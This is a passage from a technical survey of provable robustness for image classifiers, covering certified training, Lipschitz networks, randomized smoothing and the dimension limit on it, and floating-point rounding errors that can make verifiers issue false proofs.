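| Ordinary, larger network | about 95 | – | – | about 95 | under 5 | – |
| Adversarial | 88.2 | 73.3 | 1.2* | 78.2 | 41.6 | 0.0* |
| IBP | 67.5 | – | 56.0 | 48.5 | – | 35.3 |
| SABR | 77.9 | – | 63.6 | 52.7 | – | 35.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8 | – | 64.4 | 54.3 | – | 35.4 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 70.7 | 64.6 | 55.1 | 36.8 | 35.5 |
| AD-Cert | 79.2 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
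| SortNet | 67.7 | – | 56.9 | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |

*First 500 test photographs only.

The figures for ordinary training are only a rough guide, because they come from Madry and colleagues (2018), who used a larger network and a different attack. The figures for adversarial training and for CC-Dist under attack come from De Palma. The rest come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues.

The clearest evidence for the design argument is the difference between De Palma's teacher and student networks. Both have the same seven-layer architecture and classify the same photographs. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, a verifier with up to ten minutes per photograph certified the teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 photographs and the student on 64.4%. So the teacher was hard to verify because of its weights, and different training produced weights that were much easier to verify.

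This lowers the student's standard accuracy, to 6.7 points below the teacher's at a radius of 2/255 and 23 points below at 8/255. The loss also depends on the task. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the standard accuracy of De Palma's student fell 12 points, from 40.3% to 28.2%, at a radius of only 1/255.

Even a perfect verifier would add less than one percentage point to AD-Cert's certified accuracy at 8/255. The network still classified 36.7% of the photographs correctly under attack, and the verifier proved 35.8% robust, so the true figure lies between the two. Certified accuracy is low in this case because the network itself is fragile. For the adversarially trained network at the same radius, the true figure could be anywhere from almost zero to 41.6%.

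### How much progress there has been

At 2/255, certified accuracy has risen by about nine points since IBP, and standard accuracy by 12 to 14. At 8/255, certified accuracy in ReLU networks has risen only from 35.3% to 35.8%. The IBP figures in the table come from a recent reimplementation with better tuning, so they show how well the method can work rather than what Gowal and colleagues originally achieved.

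In their paper on evaluating certified training, Kaulen and colleagues suspected that older methods had been poorly tuned. They gave IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP the same number of tuning attempts and used a program to search for the best trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy was nearly six points higher than the best published result. At 8/255, each of the four methods produced some of the best trade-offs, and the differences were small. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

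Kaulen and colleagues also found that many published results are too optimistic, because researchers often choose a method's settings using the test photographs, which are meant to represent photographs the network has never seen. When Kaulen and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of the training photographs for tuning, the results on the test photographs were always worse. They say the benchmark study that supplied the table's IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP figures tuned on the test photographs.

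The ranking of the newest methods is also uncertain. De Palma trained each network six times at a radius of 8/255 and got an average certified accuracy of 35.05% with a teacher and 34.89% without, with margins of error of 0.50 and 0.39 points. AD-Cert's lead of 0.3 points over CC-Dist at that radius is smaller than either margin and could easily be due to chance. Melis and colleagues found a much larger lead at 2/255, 65.2% against 59.8%, when they ran both methods under identical conditions. But they used settings chosen for AD-Cert, and De Palma's own version of CC-Dist reached 64.6%.

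SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, is the exception to the stall. Its architecture prevents a change in the input from growing as it passes through the network. At 8/255 it certifies 40.4% of the photographs, over four points more than any ReLU network in the table, with about the same standard accuracy. This shows that certified accuracy above 36% is possible on these photographs. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius, though nobody has proved that for CIFAR-10.

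Even networks trained to be easy to verify can take a long time to check. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues found at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per photograph. With a limit of 100 seconds, it took 208 hours and led to the same set of best compromises. They would like the field to aim for networks that can be checked quickly, instead of using ever longer time limits to gain a few more proofs.

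### One architecture trained in three ways

The 2025 verification contest included a benchmark that might have isolated the effect of training. The team behind the tool CORA took one architecture, with seven layers of 250 ReLUs, and trained separate copies in the ordinary way, with IBP, and on whole sets of inputs. They did this for CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers.

α,β-CROWN settled 153 of the 180 questions, or 85%. But 131 of its answers were counterexamples and only 22 were proofs. The contest report by Kaulen and colleagues pools the three kinds of training, so its totals cannot show which of them made verification easier. A high share of settled questions is not even a good sign in itself, since a fragile network is easy to settle by finding a counterexample.

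The other tools' results suggest that the proofs were mostly easy. All six tools that scored on this benchmark proved between 19 and 22 properties, but they found anywhere from 4 to 131 counterexamples. If the proofs had been hard, the weaker tools would probably have proved fewer properties. The two robot controllers in the closed-loop contest are better evidence that training affects how hard a network is to verify.

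### What interval arithmetic can express

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that every continuous function on a bounded region can be closely approximated by a ReLU network that suits interval arithmetic, as the rewritten tent network does. For any tolerance, however small, there is a network that approximates the function within that tolerance and whose interval bounds on any box of inputs are equally close to the function's true lowest and highest values there.

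So if an accurate classifier exists that is robust with a small margin, there is also an accurate network that interval arithmetic can prove robust. There is no mathematical reason that a good classifier must be hard to verify.

However, the theorem establishes only that such a network exists. The construction in its proof covers the space of inputs with a fine grid. With ten steps for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, the grid would have 10^3072 points. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues showed in 2022 that the difficulty extends beyond this construction. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, building a network with nearly exact interval bounds is in general even harder than solving NP-complete problems, and it stays hard when starting from a robust network. Like the NP-completeness of verification, this result concerns the worst case, and training may do better on particular tasks.

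Interval arithmetic also has limits that training cannot remove. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification about those points that interval arithmetic cannot prove.

The rewritten tent network illustrates the problem. Let the answer be "high" if the output is above 0.25 and "low" otherwise, so that the inputs 0, 0.5 and 1 get the answers low, high and low. Around 0.5, the answer stays "high" for every radius below 0.25. For a radius r, interval arithmetic puts both inner ReLUs in [0, r], so its lower bound on the output is

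0.5 − r − r = 0.5 − 2r

This is above 0.25 only if r is less than 0.125, half the true radius. In the original arrangement the lower bound is 0.5 − 3r, which is above 0.25 only if r is less than about 0.083. The rewrite made the network easier to verify here too, but the radius that can be verified is still smaller than the true one.

These two theorems are compatible because they are about different situations. Baader and colleagues choose the tolerance first and then build a network to suit it, whereas Mirman and colleagues start with a finished network and then look for a specification on which interval arithmetic fails. An engineer who knows the acceptable tolerance in advance is in the first situation.

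Tighter relaxations also have limits. One is the barrier for methods that relax each ReLU separately, which the online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* traces to the triangle between a ReLU and the straight line above it. Any smaller region would either leave out values that the ReLU takes or be non-convex and so rule out the fast methods that rely on convex shapes. In 2024 Baader and colleagues proved a stronger result about whole networks. For some simple functions of several inputs, relaxing each ReLU separately cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes the function.

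Mao, Zhang and Vechev have proved that even relaxations that consider several ReLUs together cannot settle every question about every ReLU network. But they also proved that adding a manageable number of carefully designed ReLUs to a network can make such a relaxation exact, which is impossible when the verifier relaxes each ReLU separately. This gives engineers another way to make a network easier to verify, though someone still has to design the additional ReLUs and the relaxation may take a lot of computation.

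### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

At 8/255, standard accuracy drops from about 95% with ordinary training to 78% with adversarial training, and then to 55% with certified training. Part of the first drop comes from the difference in network size, and the rest comes from training the network to resist attacks, provably or not. The second drop comes from training it so that its resistance can be proved.

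The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers must lose accuracy to become resistant to small input changes, although *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* treats the loss as a mathematical fact and says that "no clever trick" will remove it. The best-known argument for this trade-off comes from Tsipras and colleagues (2019), who described an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which usually equals the label, and many weak features, which are random noise shifted very slightly towards the label.

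Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 weak ones with noise of standard deviation 1 and a shift of 0.03. Each weak feature alone is barely better than chance, but their average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can reverse all the shifts, and then the average is wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attacker cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, because that would take a change of 2, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

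Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict between accuracy on unaltered examples and accuracy under attack is part of the task, so no better classifier design could remove it. With these numbers, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered examples is right at most 19% of the time under attack.

Yang and colleagues (2020) found that the closest pair of differently labelled photographs in CIFAR-10 is about 0.21 apart in L∞ distance, nearly seven times the radius of 8/255. Regions of that radius around differently labelled photographs therefore do not overlap, so some function classifies all the photographs correctly and robustly. They blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy.

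Their measurement rules out the simplest kind of conflict, in which one altered photograph could equally well have come from either of two classes. It does not show that anyone can learn the robust function from examples. A function that gives each input the label of the closest known photograph works for the known photographs but does badly on new ones. Some of the patterns that help a classifier label new photographs accurately may be as easy to reverse as the weak features in the artificial task.

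A shortage of training examples may be part of the explanation. According to *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, robust learning can require more examples as the number of inputs grows. The guide calls this "exponentially more data", but its formula grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10 that would still mean thousands of times as many photographs. De Palma mentions that additional generated images have improved networks of SortNet's general type. That fits this explanation, and it would be hard to account for if the conflict were entirely part of the task.

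### The price of a provable classifier

These results do not support the claim that a provable classifier would do the job just as well as an ordinary one, in the way that seL4 very nearly matches other kernels. Out of 1,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs, De Palma's adversarially trained network gets about 118 wrong at the setting for 2/255, and the student about 185. At 8/255 the figures are 218 and 449. A large network with ordinary training would get about 50 wrong.

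The claim that no provable design could work is not well supported either. Certified training made a previously unverifiable architecture verifiable, SortNet exceeded the level at which ReLU networks have stalled, and the theorem by Baader and colleagues allows for much better networks. Hardness results about finding such networks give a reason to expect slow progress, but they concern the worst case, and nobody has shown that photographs are such a case.

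In the remaining sense of "poor design", a provable alternative exists but does the job less well. Whether it is the better choice depends on who might tamper with the input. Someone sorting holiday photographs would get more mistakes and no useful benefit. For a classifier that faces deliberate attacks of at most 2/255, being provably correct on about 65% of photographs may be better than being correct on 88% only as long as nobody tampers with them. At 8/255 the provable classifiers get nearly half of all unaltered photographs wrong, so an engineer who needs protection at that radius does not yet have a usable design of either kind and has good reason to look for a way to do without the classifier.

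## ImageNet classifiers with guarantees built in

Certified training makes a classifier easier to verify, but a verifier still has to check each photograph afterwards, which can take minutes even for CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet is much harder. It has 1,000 categories, and classifiers usually receive its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, a total of 150,528 inputs.

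Two designs give guarantees for ImageNet photographs without working through the on/off cases of a network's neurons. Lipschitz networks limit how much each layer can magnify a change. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. Both normally measure changes in L2 distance, and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes them as the leading methods for that distance.

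### A guarantee from the gap between two scores

A function's Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If a classifier's list of scores has constant L, moving the input by a distance r moves the scores by at most L·r.

To change the answer, the move has to close the gap between the top score and the runner-up. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount a. This closes the gap by 2a, while the scores move by a Euclidean distance of √(a² + a²), or √2·a. So if the scores move by L·r, the gap shrinks by at most √2·L·r, and the answer stays the same as long as

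r < gap / (√2·L)

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives "cat" a score of 3.1 and the runner-up, "dog", 1.7. The gap is 1.4, so no change to the input shorter than 1.4/√2 ≈ 0.99 can alter the answer. With L = 100, the same scores would guarantee a radius of only 0.0099. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same kind of certificate for other distances, and for L∞ the factor √2 becomes 2.

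Computing this guarantee takes a single run of the network, so the classifier can supply one for every picture it classifies in use. The difficulty is finding L, the network's Lipschitz constant. Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that every feed-forward network built from standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but that nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives an upper bound, which is usually far too high.

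The tent network, p(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), shows why. Its graph is never steeper than 1, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. But the first layer computes both x and x − 0.5, which can magnify a change by √2, and the last layer, with weights 1 and −2, can magnify a change by √5. The product is √10, about 3.2, so the guaranteed radius would be less than a third of the radius the true constant would give. In a deep network, the excess multiplies from layer to layer.

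### Layers that preserve length

Engineers can avoid this by giving every layer a constant of 1, because the product is then also 1. The simplest way is to divide each layer's weights by its largest magnification, but this loses much of the signal. If a layer doubles changes in one direction and leaves changes in another the same, dividing its weights by 2 makes it halve changes in the second direction. Ten such layers shrink those changes by a factor of 1,024, which may leave almost no gap between the scores.

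An orthogonal matrix does not have this problem. It rotates or reflects its input and so preserves length in every direction. Ordinary training would soon make the weights non-orthogonal, and Brau and colleagues describe three ways to prevent that:

- **A penalty in the loss.** Training punishes weights for departing from orthogonality. They end up close to orthogonal but not exactly so, and the constant is no longer strictly 1.
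- **A formula that always produces an orthogonal matrix.** In two dimensions, training could adjust an angle, and the layer would use the rotation by that angle. Any angle is allowed, so training can proceed as usual, but it has to evaluate the formula at every step.
- **An optimizer that stays among orthogonal matrices.** Each training step rotates the current matrix a little instead of adding something to it.

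The nonlinear steps matter too. A ReLU has a constant of 1, but it turns all negative values into 0 and so loses length. Many Lipschitz networks therefore use the absolute value, or a function that sorts pairs of numbers. Between 0 and 1, the tent is

0.5 − |x − 0.5|

Every step of this calculation has a constant of 1, so the product bound is exact. Written with ReLUs, |x − 0.5| is ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − x), which raises the bound to 2. As with interval arithmetic, how easy the tent is to certify depends on how the network computes it.

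A constant of 1 is not enough to ensure useful certificates, because the guaranteed radius is close to zero when the top two scores are almost equal. Training therefore has to widen the gap, for example with a loss that penalizes the network whenever the correct label's lead over the runner-up is below √2·ε, where ε is the desired radius.

### What the constraint rules out

In principle, a function with a constant of 1 can reproduce the answers of any two-class picture classifier. One such function is the distance from each picture to the boundary between the classes, with a minus sign on one side. It never changes by more than the picture moves, so its constant is 1, and its sign gives the same answers as the original classifier. Its certificate would equal the true distance to the boundary.

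The practical limit comes from the layers that engineers know how to build. Most image classifiers rely on convolutions, small patterns of weights that slide across the picture. In *LipNeXt*, for example, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) consider a convolution that wraps around at the edges and acts on a single channel (one layer of values, such as the red part of a picture). They prove that it preserves length only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which means it can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign.

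A simple edge detector subtracts each pixel from its neighbour. It returns zero for any uniform grey image, so it loses the difference between light grey and dark grey. It also doubles the amplitude of alternating stripes, which makes its Lipschitz constant 2. Halving its output would reduce the constant to 1 but would not restore the lost difference.

LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It combines neighbouring pixels while preserving vector length by shifting some channels one pixel in each direction and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2%. LipNeXt also omits attention, the central operation of transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

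### Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

Lipschitz networks were small for a long time. Hu and colleagues report that most had at most 32 million parameters and that earlier attempts to enlarge them soon stopped helping. The usual test radius is 36/255, about 0.14. This allows one colour value to change by 36 brightness steps, or 1,296 of the image's 150,528 values to change by one step each.

At this radius, LiResNet (2023), with 51 million parameters, certified 35.0% of ImageNet photographs and had a standard accuracy of 45.6%. BRONet (2025), with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% and had a standard accuracy of 49.3%. The largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters, reached 41.2% and 57.0% on the same two measures.

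Hu and colleagues describe this as a gain of 3 points over earlier work. The gain looks smaller in their own table, where BRONet certified 40.7%, half a point less than LipNeXt, when trained with additional computer-generated images. LipNeXt did not use such images, but it had 23 times as many parameters. Its lead in standard accuracy is larger, at 4.7 points.

Larger models still do better. In a test with 400 of the ImageNet categories and a radius of 1, making LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper than 32 layers did little. On the full set of categories, going from one billion to two billion parameters added about one percentage point at either radius. Ordinary classifiers are still far more accurate on unaltered photographs. BEiT, with 305 million parameters, gets 88.6% right.

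### Voting under noise

Randomized smoothing leaves the network as it is and changes how people use it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, which they call the base classifier. They add random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value and ask which label the base classifier gives most often. That label is the answer of the smoothed classifier. If the top label's share of the votes is at least p, and p is above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

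R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the guaranteed radius is about 1.16.

The proof rests on a worst case. The noisy copies of a cat picture form a cloud centred on the original, and the base classifier might label 99% of the cloud "cat" and 1% "dog". An attack moves the centre of the cloud, and it can change the vote with the smallest move if all the "dog" points lie beyond a flat boundary straight ahead. For exactly 1% of the cloud to lie beyond this boundary, it must be 2.33σ from the centre. The vote changes only when the centre reaches the boundary, so the attack has to move the picture by 2.33σ, and by at least that much for any other arrangement of the "dog" points.

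Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from the vote share alone. They point to a related result that the vote share, after the transformation Φ⁻¹, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Noise thus bounds the Lipschitz constant, as orthogonal layers do, but without constraining the network's own layers.

The smoothing theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, whose weights can be as opaque as those of any other network. Smoothing can therefore add a guarantee to a finished, opaque system, which is the approach that *Design, Implement and Verify* rejects. But the guarantee covers only local robustness, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, whose answers can differ from those of the base classifier.

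### Sampling, cost and error

Nobody can compute the exact vote share of a neural network, because that would mean running it on every possible noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues estimate it for each picture in three steps:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound p that would exceed the true share in at most 0.1% of cases. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise decline to answer.

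If the classifier labels 99,000 of the 100,000 copies "cat", the lower bound is about 0.989. Using this bound instead of the observed fraction, 0.99, reduces the radius by less than 2%.

The sample size limits the radius even when the vote is unanimous. If all n copies agree, the lower bound at an error rate of 0.001 is

p = 0.001^(1/n)

For n = 100,000 this is 0.99993, which caps the radius at 3.8σ. The cap is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies and about 4.35σ with a million. An engineer who wants a much larger radius therefore has to use stronger noise, which makes pictures harder to recognize.

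Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds in 2019, and Cohen and colleagues tested only 500. Small test sets are still common. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses 500 ImageNet photographs, with 10,000 noisy copies of each.

Getting an answer without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program declined to answer for 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. Even within the guaranteed radius, an attacker can make the program decline by changing a picture so that the top two labels get nearly equal votes.

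The guarantee is also weaker than a proof by a sound verifier. With an error rate of 0.001, about one in every 1,000 certificates could be false, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical. Lowering the rate seems to require few extra samples, although they argue that it requires many. With 100,000 unanimous votes, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the cap only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ. The better objection is that smoothing needs many runs even at the higher error rate.

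### Removing the noise first

An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy pictures because it wasn't trained on any. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures, which lowered its accuracy. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead removed the noise before classification. They used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures and can therefore estimate what a noisy picture looked like without the noise.

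Each noisy copy passes once through the diffusion model and then through BEiT. Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps, but a single step was faster and worked better here. Carlini and colleagues suggest that repeated steps destroy information about the original image, because each step adds a little noise. The smoothing theorem still applies, because the denoiser and BEiT together count as one base classifier.

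"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5, 14 points more than the best earlier method, using only models that others had already trained. The advantage disappears at large radii. At a radius of 3, it certified 13.1%, well below the 23.4% certified by the best specially trained classifier of the time.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the remaining loss to the denoiser's errors. When the denoiser estimates the noise incorrectly, the classifier receives an image unlike those it was trained on. They search for noise that makes these errors especially harmful and train the classifier on the resulting images. At a radius of 3, they certify 29%.

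The table compares both designs, in percent. "Runs" is the approximate number of times the network has to run to certify one photograph.

| Classifier | Runs | Standard (radius 0.5) | Certified (radius 0.5) | Standard (radius 1) | Certified (radius 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 1 | – | – | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| LipNeXt, two billion parameters | 1 | – | – | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 67 | 49 | 57 | 37 |
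| Smoothing with denoiser, Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 77.1 | 54.3 |
| Smoothing with denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues | 10,000 | 79 | 74 | 79 | 64 |

At a radius of 1, the best smoothed classifier certifies nearly three times as many photographs as the largest LipNeXt. The exact figure is uncertain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, with a margin of error of about nine points either way, while Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000. Part of the gap may also come from the training data, since the denoising methods start from models trained on additional data and LipNeXt was trained on ImageNet alone.

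Smoothing's lead requires much more computation. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying takes 1.5 seconds per image, in batches of 32. At 1.5 seconds per image, 10,000 runs would take about four hours, or about eight minutes if that time covers a whole batch. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a linear approximation of the network, and reports a speedup of nearly ten times. That would still be far too slow for a car's camera, where a Lipschitz network could certify every frame.

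### The limit from the number of inputs

An L2 guarantee also implies an L∞ guarantee, but a smaller one. Changing each of d inputs by ε produces an L2 distance of ε·√d, so an L2 radius of R covers an L∞ radius of

R / √d

For an ImageNet photograph, √d is 388, so an L2 radius of 1 allows every colour value to change by only 0.0026, about two-thirds of one brightness step. An L∞ radius of 8/255, a standard setting for CIFAR-10, would require an L2 radius of 12.2. The radius is capped at 3.8σ even if every vote agrees, so σ would have to be at least 3.2. Noise that strong would hide the picture, because pixel values run only from 0 to 1.

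Other kinds of noise do not help much. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved this for a large class of distributions that add independent noise to every input. For any distance Lp with p above 2, the largest radius that smoothing can guarantee shrinks at least as fast as

1 / d^(1/2 − 1/p)

For L∞, where p is infinite, the rate is 1/√d, the same as for Gaussian noise. Uniform noise from a box does worse, with a rate of 1/d.

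If an attacker moves each of the d input values by ε, the centre of the noise cloud moves by ε·√d. Once that distance is many times σ, the old and new clouds barely overlap, and votes from one provide almost no information about votes from the other.

The theorem applies to a given strength of noise, and Cohen and colleagues had already pointed out that larger pictures tolerate stronger noise. Enlarging a picture from 56 by 56 pixels to 224 by 224 turns each old pixel into a block of 16. Averaging each block reduces the noise by a factor of 4, so σ can be four times as large without making the picture harder to recognize. The L∞ radius stays the same because √d also grows by a factor of 4. Adding pixels therefore doesn't reduce the radius if they only show the same content in finer detail.

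A similar qualification applies to Wu and colleagues' bound on the L2 radius, which *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) presents as showing that even this radius shrinks with √d. The bound is proportional to the typical length of the noise divided by √d. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that length grows with √d, so the bound stays close to 5σ regardless of the number of inputs.

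Noise can also erase a class. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives examples in which a class occupies a bounded region and the largest guaranteed radius shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows. If all cat pictures lay within a ball of radius 1, noise with σ = 0.01 would push almost every noisy copy of an ImageNet-sized picture outside it, because the noise would have a length of about 3.9. Real classes cannot be shaped like that, because Cohen and colleagues used σ = 0.25, which gives noise of length 97, and still classified 67% of photographs correctly.

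Some researchers try to get around the limit by collecting more information. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also takes votes under a second noise distribution. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) lists this approach as a possible solution but says that little work has addressed the problem rather than just analysed it.

The limit is less severe for small photographs. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs, so √d is only 55. With a classifier fine-tuned on denoised pictures, Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 photographs at an L2 radius of 0.5, which covers an L∞ radius of 2.3/255. Networks with L∞ certified training reach about the same certified accuracy at 2/255, but their standard accuracy is around 80%, compared with 91.2% for the smoothed classifier. Someone who has additional training data, accepts a small chance of error and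 can do 100,000 runs per photograph can therefore recover much of the accuracy lost to certified training. The advantage is gone at 8/255, which requires an L2 radius of 1.74. The smoothed classifier's certified accuracy has already fallen to 35.5% at a radius of 1, below the 40.4% that SortNet certifies at 8/255.

### Does robustness in a small ball matter?

Critics object that neither attackers nor cameras confine themselves to small L2 distances. Some everyday changes to a 224-by-224 photograph show how far outside the guarantees they can fall:

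- Brightening every colour value by one step, which nobody would notice, produces an L2 distance of 1.5.
- Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel, if it contains a single vertical edge between black and white, produces a distance of about 26.
- Putting a sticker of 10 by 10 pixels on an object can produce a distance of up to 17.

*Position* (2025) takes up the security side of this objection, stating in its subtitle that certified robustness does not yet imply model security. It notes that smoothing's guarantees concern additive perturbations, which add something to each pixel value. Brau and colleagues mention that a certificate shows only that an answer is stable, so the answer can still be wrong. A classifier that confidently mistakes a cat for a dog will have a certificate for "dog".

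One reply is that small-ball robustness is a minimum requirement. If an invisible change can make a classifier label a cat as an ostrich, the classifier is also unsafe against any attacker who can make larger changes. This is a good reason to worry about classifiers that fail the test, but passing it is only weak evidence that a classifier can be trusted.

A stronger reply is that people can use a certificate while the system is running. Suppose a classifier labels an incoming picture "stop sign" with a guaranteed radius of 1. If an attacker altered the picture by less than 1, the user knows, without seeing the original, that it would have got the same label. Similarly, if a sensor's errors are known to be smaller than the radius, the certificate rules them out as the cause of a wrong label. It does not help against the sticker, because a distance of 17 is far beyond any radius in the table.

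Researchers have also changed what the guarantee covers. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes smoothing with unequal noise, which allows larger changes in some directions than in others. Another option is to randomize the change itself instead of the pixels. To protect against changes in brightness, one can add the same random amount to every pixel, take a vote, and use the same formula. With σ = 0.1 and a vote share of 0.99, no uniform brightening or darkening by less than 0.23 can alter the answer. Changing every value by 0.23 amounts to an L2 distance of 89. The guarantee can be this large because brightness is a single number, so the limit from the number of inputs does not apply.

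Rotation is harder because a rotated picture's pixels no longer line up with the grid, so the computer has to estimate the new values from neighbouring ones. Rotating by 3 degrees and then by 4 therefore does not give exactly the same picture as rotating by 7, and a proof has to allow for the difference. *Certified defense to image transformations via randomized smoothing* and *TSS: transformation-specific smoothing for robustness certification* extend smoothing to changes of this kind. A 2025 paper on a method called COMMIT does so for systems that combine several sensors.

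These certificates address the objection for changes described by a few numbers, such as an angle or a brightness level. Each covers only the changes it was built for, so a guarantee against rotation does not extend to fog. Dirt on the lens, glare and graffiti can also alter a car's camera images, and nobody has a complete description of these changes from which to build a certificate.

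## When a proof was wrong: rounding errors and faulty verifiers

The proofs and certificates described so far are about mathematical functions, but the networks people run are programs that round their numbers. The verifier is also a program and may have bugs. Researchers have found false "proved" verdicts caused by rounding and by verifier bugs.

### Computers round their sums

Neural networks commonly run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits of each number and rounds the result of every operation. One consequence is that the order of addition matters. Take the sum

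16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

Suppose a computer calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 in 32-bit floating point. If it works from left to right, it rounds the first result, 16,777,217, to 16,777,216 because 16,777,217 has no exact representation in that format, and the final result is 0. A computer that combines the two large numbers first gets 1, which is correct. If the sum were the score for "cat" minus the score for "dog", the first computer would give a tie and the second would answer "cat".

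A single neuron in an image classifier may add up thousands of products, and software libraries add them in whatever order runs fastest on a given processor. The rounding errors are usually much smaller than in this example, but most verifiers ignore them and assume exact real arithmetic. Verifiers also do their own calculations in floating point, so their bounds can be slightly wrong too.

Rounding can break a property that is true on paper. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU:

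x / (1 + |x|)

In real arithmetic, the SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up. A verifier that reasons about real numbers could correctly prove that SoftSign never decreases, and the program would still violate that property.

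### Pictures on the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit this gap. They tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a network into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver. Their networks classified handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and they ran them with five different implementations of convolution, two for ordinary processors and three for GPUs. The search for a false verdict had three steps:

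1. Darken a picture until the verifier only just proves it robust and would no longer do so if the picture were very slightly darker.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value until rounding tips the network over.

They found such pictures for all five implementations, although the verifier had reported that none existed. Each implementation needed its own search because its rounding errors were different. In a separate check, they changed a single pixel value by up to a millionth, and the scores jumped erratically. No ReLU had switched on or off, so the jumps came from rounding.

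These pictures are extremely close to the limit of what the network can withstand, so the result does not cast doubt on proofs with a comfortable margin. The starting pictures were also artificially darkened, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test photographs. An attacker who also supplies the network can build one that misleads a verifier or hides behaviour that efficient tests cannot find.

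A verifier can protect itself by allowing for the largest possible rounding error. For a sum of n products in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the error is at most about

n × 0.00000006 × (the sum of the products' sizes)

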